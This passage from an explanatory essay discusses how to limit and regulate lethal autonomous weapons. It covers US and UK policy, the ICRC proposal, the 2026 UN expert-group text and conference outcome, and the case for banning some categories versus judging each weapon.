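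The time limit still helps because somebody can check the area again before each launch, and the commander can wait if a bus convoy has arrived. Without that check, the limit does little except increase the number of weapons used.

Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. A time limit requires only a clock, but a geographic limit depends on navigation, and an enemy who spoofs satellite signals may lead the weapon out of the permitted area. A limit on the type of target depends on the recognition software, which may be the part that fails. A commander who doubts the software should therefore rely mainly on limits on time and numbers, and on choosing an area with few civilians.

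### American and British policy

Directive 3000.09 makes some of these limits part of American policy. The January 2023 version requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Scharre (2023) concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The 2023 version also added a requirement that the relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources.

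The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, which may be sensible partly because human approval has limits. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against objects such as missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

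Developers must test a weapon realistically and test it again after changes, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate. Reviewers can therefore treat a missile-defence gun differently from a drone over a city. It also means an outsider can't tell whether a weapon passed because of 3,000 successful trials or 30.

The Pentagon has been planning a revision of the directive, which Senator Gallego wrote about in his June 2026 letter. Sari (2026), a legal study of how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the January 2023 version. Senate bill S.4697, as published by the U.S. Congress, would define an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the word "or", a drone that flies itself to a vehicle its operator has chosen would apparently count, though it doesn't under the directive.

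In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size. He said the cut would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut doesn't end testing. But it leaves fewer people who have no stake in a weapon's success to check whether the trials were independent and realistic, at a time when the Pentagon wants many more autonomous systems.

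The policy Britain set out in 2022 rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". An official could take that phrase to mean that a human must approve each target, or that a human must carefully choose the area and time beforehand. Officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. If Britain drops it, officials would probably use the second interpretation in practice.

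### The Red Cross proposal

Both national policies leave the judgement about each weapon to the government that wants to use it. The ICRC wants international law to settle some cases in advance. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. For all others, it proposes limits on the type of target, duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict them to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and require human supervisors who can step in and switch the weapon off.

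*Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the main legal concern about autonomous weapons is that their effects are hard to predict and limit. An army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. It can hardly do any of these if it doesn't know what a weapon is likely to attack.

The proposal does not specify how predictable a weapon must be. Testers may know that a recognition model errs in 1 per cent of cases without being able to predict which ones. That might be acceptable for a weapon used against ships in an empty sea but not for one used on a busy road, which suggests that the ban would have to depend on the setting as well as the weapon.

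The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, would go a little further and prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice", *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* reports (Edwards, 2026). If the ban covered only weapons designed to target people, a state could call its weapon an anti-vehicle system and use it against cars because of the people inside.

### The September 2026 text

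In September 2026, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a set of non-binding elements for a possible instrument. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes three parts of the text: a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on late changes. The final text covers only the laws of war instead of all international law, and it no longer mentions ethics, design or development.

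The group also removed the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. That matters for testing because the trials measure reliability, and investigators need traceability after an accident. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said at a meeting the following week that the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A strict reader could take this to require much the same evidence, but someone else could claim to understand a weapon without ever stating its failure rate.

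Under paragraph 25, the text covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the operator. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could cover a loose network in which different sensors and computers take part in each attack. The network as a whole might then need a legal review, although nobody could list all its combinations in advance. The chair thought the two wordings meant the same thing.

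In a session recorded by the United Nations, the chair also explained that the description depends on what a system can do rather than on its purpose. Patriot would therefore seem to count even when a person approves each shot. The chair added that a weapon falls inside the description if officers have chosen only a category of target, such as tanks, and the weapon decides which ones to attack, but may fall outside it if they have chosen a particular enemy formation.

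The states reached consensus on the text but still disagreed about what it should lead to. Türkiye said for the record that it read "must" as referring only to duties each state already had, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the text to start negotiations.

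### What the November conference decided

Before the Review Conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". During its two-year mandate, the expert group may also recommend whether the result should become a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

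Diplomats blamed Russia most. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Guardian, says that Russia stalled from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept but hesitated over a binding treaty. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states as open to a new protocol, so some of them may have preferred a non-binding agreement without refusing a binding one.

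Supporters of a treaty could instead call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. This requires a majority of its parties, at least 65, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, which is enough in principle, but some may be unwilling to go ahead without the major military powers. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions left the convention's process and concluded their own treaty in 2008. Neither Russia nor Ukraine joined it, and both have used cluster munitions in their war.

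### Banning some weapons or judging each one

Russia argues that existing law is enough, that states should decide for themselves how to control their weapons, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The last claim may be true of some weapons, and it is the best reason for judging each system separately. A ban on a whole category would also forbid any weapon in it that proved safer than soldiers. Arkin's robot at a checkpoint, which can wait longer than a frightened soldier before firing, would be illegal under the ICRC's proposal if it chose for itself which people to shoot.

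Reviewing each system separately works only if the reviewers have good evidence and are willing to reject a system. A government at war may have too little time for 3,000 realistic trials and little desire to publish bad results. Austria warned that separate national approaches could undermine the law, since two armies might examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions. The UN human rights office adds that weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, which wouldn't review them at all. A national review of one weapon is unlikely to account for that risk.

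The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that target people. Testers can drive a tank past a sensor thousands of times and know the right answer each time. They can't easily stage thousands of realistic encounters with people who are surrendering, wounded or carrying a rifle to protect their farm, and even experts may disagree about the right answer. A good test result for such a weapon would be weaker evidence of safety than the same result for one that attacks ships. The checkpoint robot could also keep most of its advantage if a remote operator decided when to fire, since the operator wouldn't be in danger either. Jamming would cut the operator's link to the robot, but a force could have the robot hold its fire when it loses contact, or put the checkpoint where a cable can reach it.

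The case for banning autonomous missile defence is weak. The targets are easy to recognise, people may be too slow to respond, and the ICRC doesn't propose banning such weapons unless they are unpredictable. It is harder to decide whether to ban anti-vehicle drones, because their safety depends heavily on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. A treaty could address this by limiting the area and time in which the drones operate, but not with a simple list of permitted weapons.

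Both approaches are hard to enforce because a government could change a drone's software after the inspectors leave. A treaty could require states to keep logs of each attack and give them to investigators after a suspected violation. Those logs would also help in judging individual systems, but the September text no longer mentions traceability.
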